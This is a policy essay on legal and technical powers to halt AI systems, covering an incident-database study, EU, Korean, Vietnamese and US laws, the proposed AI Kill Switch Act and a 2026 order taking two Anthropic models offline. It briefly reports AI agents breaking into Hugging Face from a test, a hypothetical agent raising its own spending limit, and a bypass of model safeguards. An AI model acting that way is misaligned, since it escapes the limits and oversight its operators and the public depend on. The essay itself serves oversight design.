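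The person who approves the restart shouldn't profit from it. A procurement officer with a savings bonus has a reason to see a weak fix as good enough, and so does a builder who earns a fee for each order. The medical director also needs evidence that doesn't come from the builder. The SEC's settlement required Knight to pay for an independent consultant acceptable to the SEC's staff, and the consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. After a serious failure, a hospital and its builder could hire a reviewer on similar terms. A pharmacist who works alone could ask a colleague at another pharmacy to approve the restart.

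Someone who gains nothing from the agent may also keep it off for too long, because they don't have to make the phone calls it would have made. Perez suggests that emergency stop orders by public authorities should expire after a short period unless renewed with fresh reasons. That protects companies from indefinite orders, but it would be dangerous for the hospital's own stop, because the agent could restart when everyone was too busy to renew it. A better rule is to keep the agent off until the medical director approves a restart, and to require a written decision within two working days that either allows the restart or lists what is still missing.

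## Laws and public powers to halt an AI system

Usually nobody stops an AI system while it is causing harm. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and found no stop in 972 (about 80%).

The study began with 1,400 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure set in advance. This removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. The study didn't count withdrawing a product after the harm was over as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop.

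The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of them, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a kill switch in the usual sense of a technical mechanism built into the system.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. In 506 of these, a stop was technically available, but no one had the legal authority to use or demand it. In the other 126, the technology was missing. One of the legal gaps involved COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors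 and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. The study's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents. The study therefore provides very little evidence about agents like a hospital's purchasing agent.

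### How far to trust the incident study

The database contains only reported incidents. If a pharmacist stops a bad order without reporting it, the order will probably never appear there, so the true share of problems that people stop may be well above 20%.

In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. They could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the result in five.

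The finding about missing authority mostly reflects how the study classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Its rules treated these as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases where authority was found missing. Under the extreme assumption that all 331 were technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in only 175 of the 632 cases, or 28%.

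The finding for agentic systems doesn't have this weakness, although it rests on just 35 cases. It suggests that giving officials the authority to stop agents won't be enough unless someone is also required to build a way to stop them.

### What forty instruments require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a company to end a conversation. If these thirteen count as one, the result is seven out of 28. The survey leaves out laws on particular industries, such as vehicle codes, so some regulators may have powers that it doesn't cover.

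Most of the seven would do little to stop a purchasing agent. California's AI Transparency Act makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels identifying AI-generated content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly about illegal content. The country's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to take measures such as limiting or stopping the service, and to keep the relevant records.

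Only the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law and Vietnam's AI law provide for stopping a system in operation. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release, but not halting a model that customers already use.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or similar procedure, but leaves its use to the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system. No public authority can press the button or order that person to press it.

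Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

This duty fits the idea of an accountable principal well, but it has two weaknesses. The deployer has to judge the danger itself, often with little information beyond what the provider supplies, and it is required to suspend only its own use. If two hundred hospitals run the same product and one suspends it, the other 199 can keep using it until they, the provider or an authority act.

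Neither duty applies before December 2027, and a purchasing agent may never count as high-risk.

National authorities have broader powers over products. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must act itself. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. The authority can also require action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. These powers are better suited to defective products than to agents that can do harm within minutes, such as by emptying a bank account.

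Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to restrict models' market access since 2 August 2026. Withdrawing a model would affect every customer that relies on it, so withdrawal is a poor way to deal with one faulty purchasing product.

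The Act can also put the duty to act on a company that is less able to stop the system. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, even if another company still runs the underlying model. The original provider must normally cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these duties are meant for checking compliance, not for stopping the system. The Act also does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

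### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The trigger is good because the agency can act before anyone is hurt. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a hospital to stop an agent that the hospital has no quick way to stop. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government.

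South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It lets the minister order a company to end or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law also provides for research into how an emergency shutdown could work.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. If the wrong heparin seriously injured a patient in Hanoi, the hospital would have to report the incident, and the developer would have to fix, suspend or recall the agent.

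The main weakness of these powers is that they apply only after a serious incident, with one temporary exception. If a system was already running when the law took effect, the authority can also act on a risk of serious harm during a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

None of the forty instruments settles who may let a stopped system restart, or on what evidence.

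### Two American proposals

The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its current form in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what that authority should do next.

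California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024 with the bill S.B. 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would also let a public official order an AI system to be stopped.

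| | S.B. 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop a system | Developers of covered models and, in some cases, operators of computing clusters | Companies that offer others a system whose development took over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What they must be able to do | Shut down training, the model and all the derivatives they control | Stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down |
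| Who decides on a stop | The developer, under conditions it sets in advance | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| When an official can order one | No equivalent power | After a "covered incident" |
| Evidence to preserve during a stop | No such requirement | The model's weights and telemetry (data on how it ran) |
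| Review of an order | Not applicable | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing the rules.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received an order would have to notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had carried the order out. The Secretary would then have to verify this, for example through an audit or inspection, whereas the EU's approach doesn't require anyone to check that the system has stopped. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

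However, the definition of a covered incident sets uneven thresholds for harm. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, so one patient's death from the wrong heparin would fall well short. But a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, requires no minimum harm. An agent that raised its own spending limit might therefore qualify even if it never spent the money. The Secretary's order would still have to be proportionate.

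Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that incident. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that the agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they reached the open internet. The bill should settle this by covering any test that affects someone else's systems, whether or not the model is on sale.

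It also wouldn't require a hospital to be able to stop its own agent, because a hospital doesn't sell AI on that scale. Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047 applies too, since an agent that runs on a cheaper model can still order the wrong drug.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If Congress doesn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

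The bill also has competition. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw a planned bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

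### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government caused two AI models to be withdrawn without any law designed for the purpose. Perez reconstructs what happened from Anthropic's statements and news reports.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with automated filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

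On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The order was an export-control directive that cited national-security authorities. The government didn't publish it or state its exact legal basis. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier provided no basis for the directive and stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

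The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that this method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

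The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

The system's return to service was handled better than its shutdown. Service resumed only after the government had checked a specific fix, which is more than any of the laws in the survey would require. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the original danger justified the order, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The shutdown was also much broader than the order, which concerned foreigners. For example, a hospital in Ohio would have lost its purchasing agent if the agent ran on Fable 5.

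### Should governments have an emergency power?

Suppose a faulty update causes one company's AI purchasing agent to order the wrong heparin at 200 hospitals overnight. A pharmacist at one hospital notices, stops that hospital's agent and calls the builder, but nobody answers. Unless the other hospitals notice too, stopping their agents requires someone with authority over the builder's suppliers.

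This case is the best argument for a public emergency power. The hospital can't give orders to the builder's cloud supplier, and a court would need a claimant, evidence and time. The builder may also be slow to admit a fault that could drive away customers. Perez proposes letting a public agency order cloud suppliers, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specific activity when serious harm is imminent. No law in the survey covers these companies in that role.

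The June directive is another argument for a dedicated law. Governments can already halt AI systems using powers meant for other purposes, but those powers may lack suitable rules on evidence, review or restarting. A dedicated law could supply these rules. It should also limit the use of other powers to halt AI systems, because it would protect companies much less if officials could still use export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

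The main risk is that officials will stop too much on weak evidence. In the earlier example, freezing one hospital's purchasing overnight was worthwhile if the probability of a real fault was above 0.2%, and the same threshold applies to suspending the product at all 200 hospitals. But suppose that shutting down the underlying model for all its customers costs $100 million. With $1 million of harm at stake at each hospital, or $200 million in total, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of a real fault is above 50%.

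An emergency law should require the narrowest stop that would work. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this, because it would let the Secretary order a company to suspend one account or one pattern of use. But officials may prefer a broad stop, since the public would blame them for a disaster, while the harm from an unnecessary shutdown would be spread over thousands of customers.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government that can take a company's main product offline within hours could use that power to punish a critic or extract a favour. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would first appeal to the same Secretary who issued the order, and the order would stay in force during the appeal. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail. The company could then go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A company could easily lose more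 than the 19 days Anthropic lost, even if the order was unjustified.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. This is a good reason to reject a vague shutdown power, but a weaker objection to one that applies only to serious and imminent harm, requires written reasons and expires within a few days unless a judge renews it. The government could withhold details that would help attackers, but it should publish the rest.

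Even a well-designed power to halt AI systems would have gaps. An order to a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and foreign suppliers may ignore the order. For an AI purchasing agent, an order to wholesalers and payment services would probably work better, because the agent can't buy anything without them.

A narrow emergency power seems worth having despite these risks, mainly because a fault in a widely used product can harm people at many organisations before any of them understands the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would be a reasonable starting point if Congress added an expiry date, conditions for restarting and faster independent review. The Act should also let the Secretary act before an incident when the danger is imminent.

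### What the principal and the state should each do

A public power shouldn't replace the principal's own duty to stop. The hospital is closer to the danger and can act on weaker evidence, because stopping its own agent affects fewer people. The work could be divided like this:

| | The hospital, as principal | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping | Keeps a tested way to stop its agent, and gets its suppliers to agree to help | Requires providers, cloud suppliers and similar companies to be able to stop the parts they control |
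| Decision to stop | Suspends its own use on reasonable suspicion | Orders a stop when harm is serious and imminent and the companies can't or won't act |
| Evidence | Keeps its logs and reports serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time | Tests companies' claims independently and warns other users |
| Essential services | Keeps the wards supplied without the agent | Sets a minimum level of service for each sector |
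| Restart | Decides when its own agent is safe to use again | Sets the conditions for lifting its order and checks that the company has met them |

The hospital may already have some of these duties under ordinary negligence law. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that no responsible director or public official could approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, since published incidents have made the danger foreseeable. A court might agree, but a hospital would know much better what to do if a law or regulator required it in advance to have a tested way to stop the agent.

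Perez found no existing rule that requires hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to run essential services without AI. The June withdrawal is a good argument for one, because a hospital can do everything right and still lose its agent for 19 days over a dispute between the model provider and the government.

The state's hardest task is getting reliable evidence, because the developer usually knows the most about a model and has the most to lose if the model is stopped. The EU has a panel of independent scientists that can warn the Commission about a dangerous model but can't demand access to the model itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but they could presumably withdraw, since no law requires it.

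A single agency should also be in charge. The June executive order divides AI security tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead, and none of the five was involved when Anthropic's models went offline. The agency should take calls at night, know whom to contact at each major provider, and rehearse with those contacts. It should be able to work without the systems it may order stopped, because an agency that used Fable 5 to sort its incident reports would have lost it on 12 June along with everyone else.
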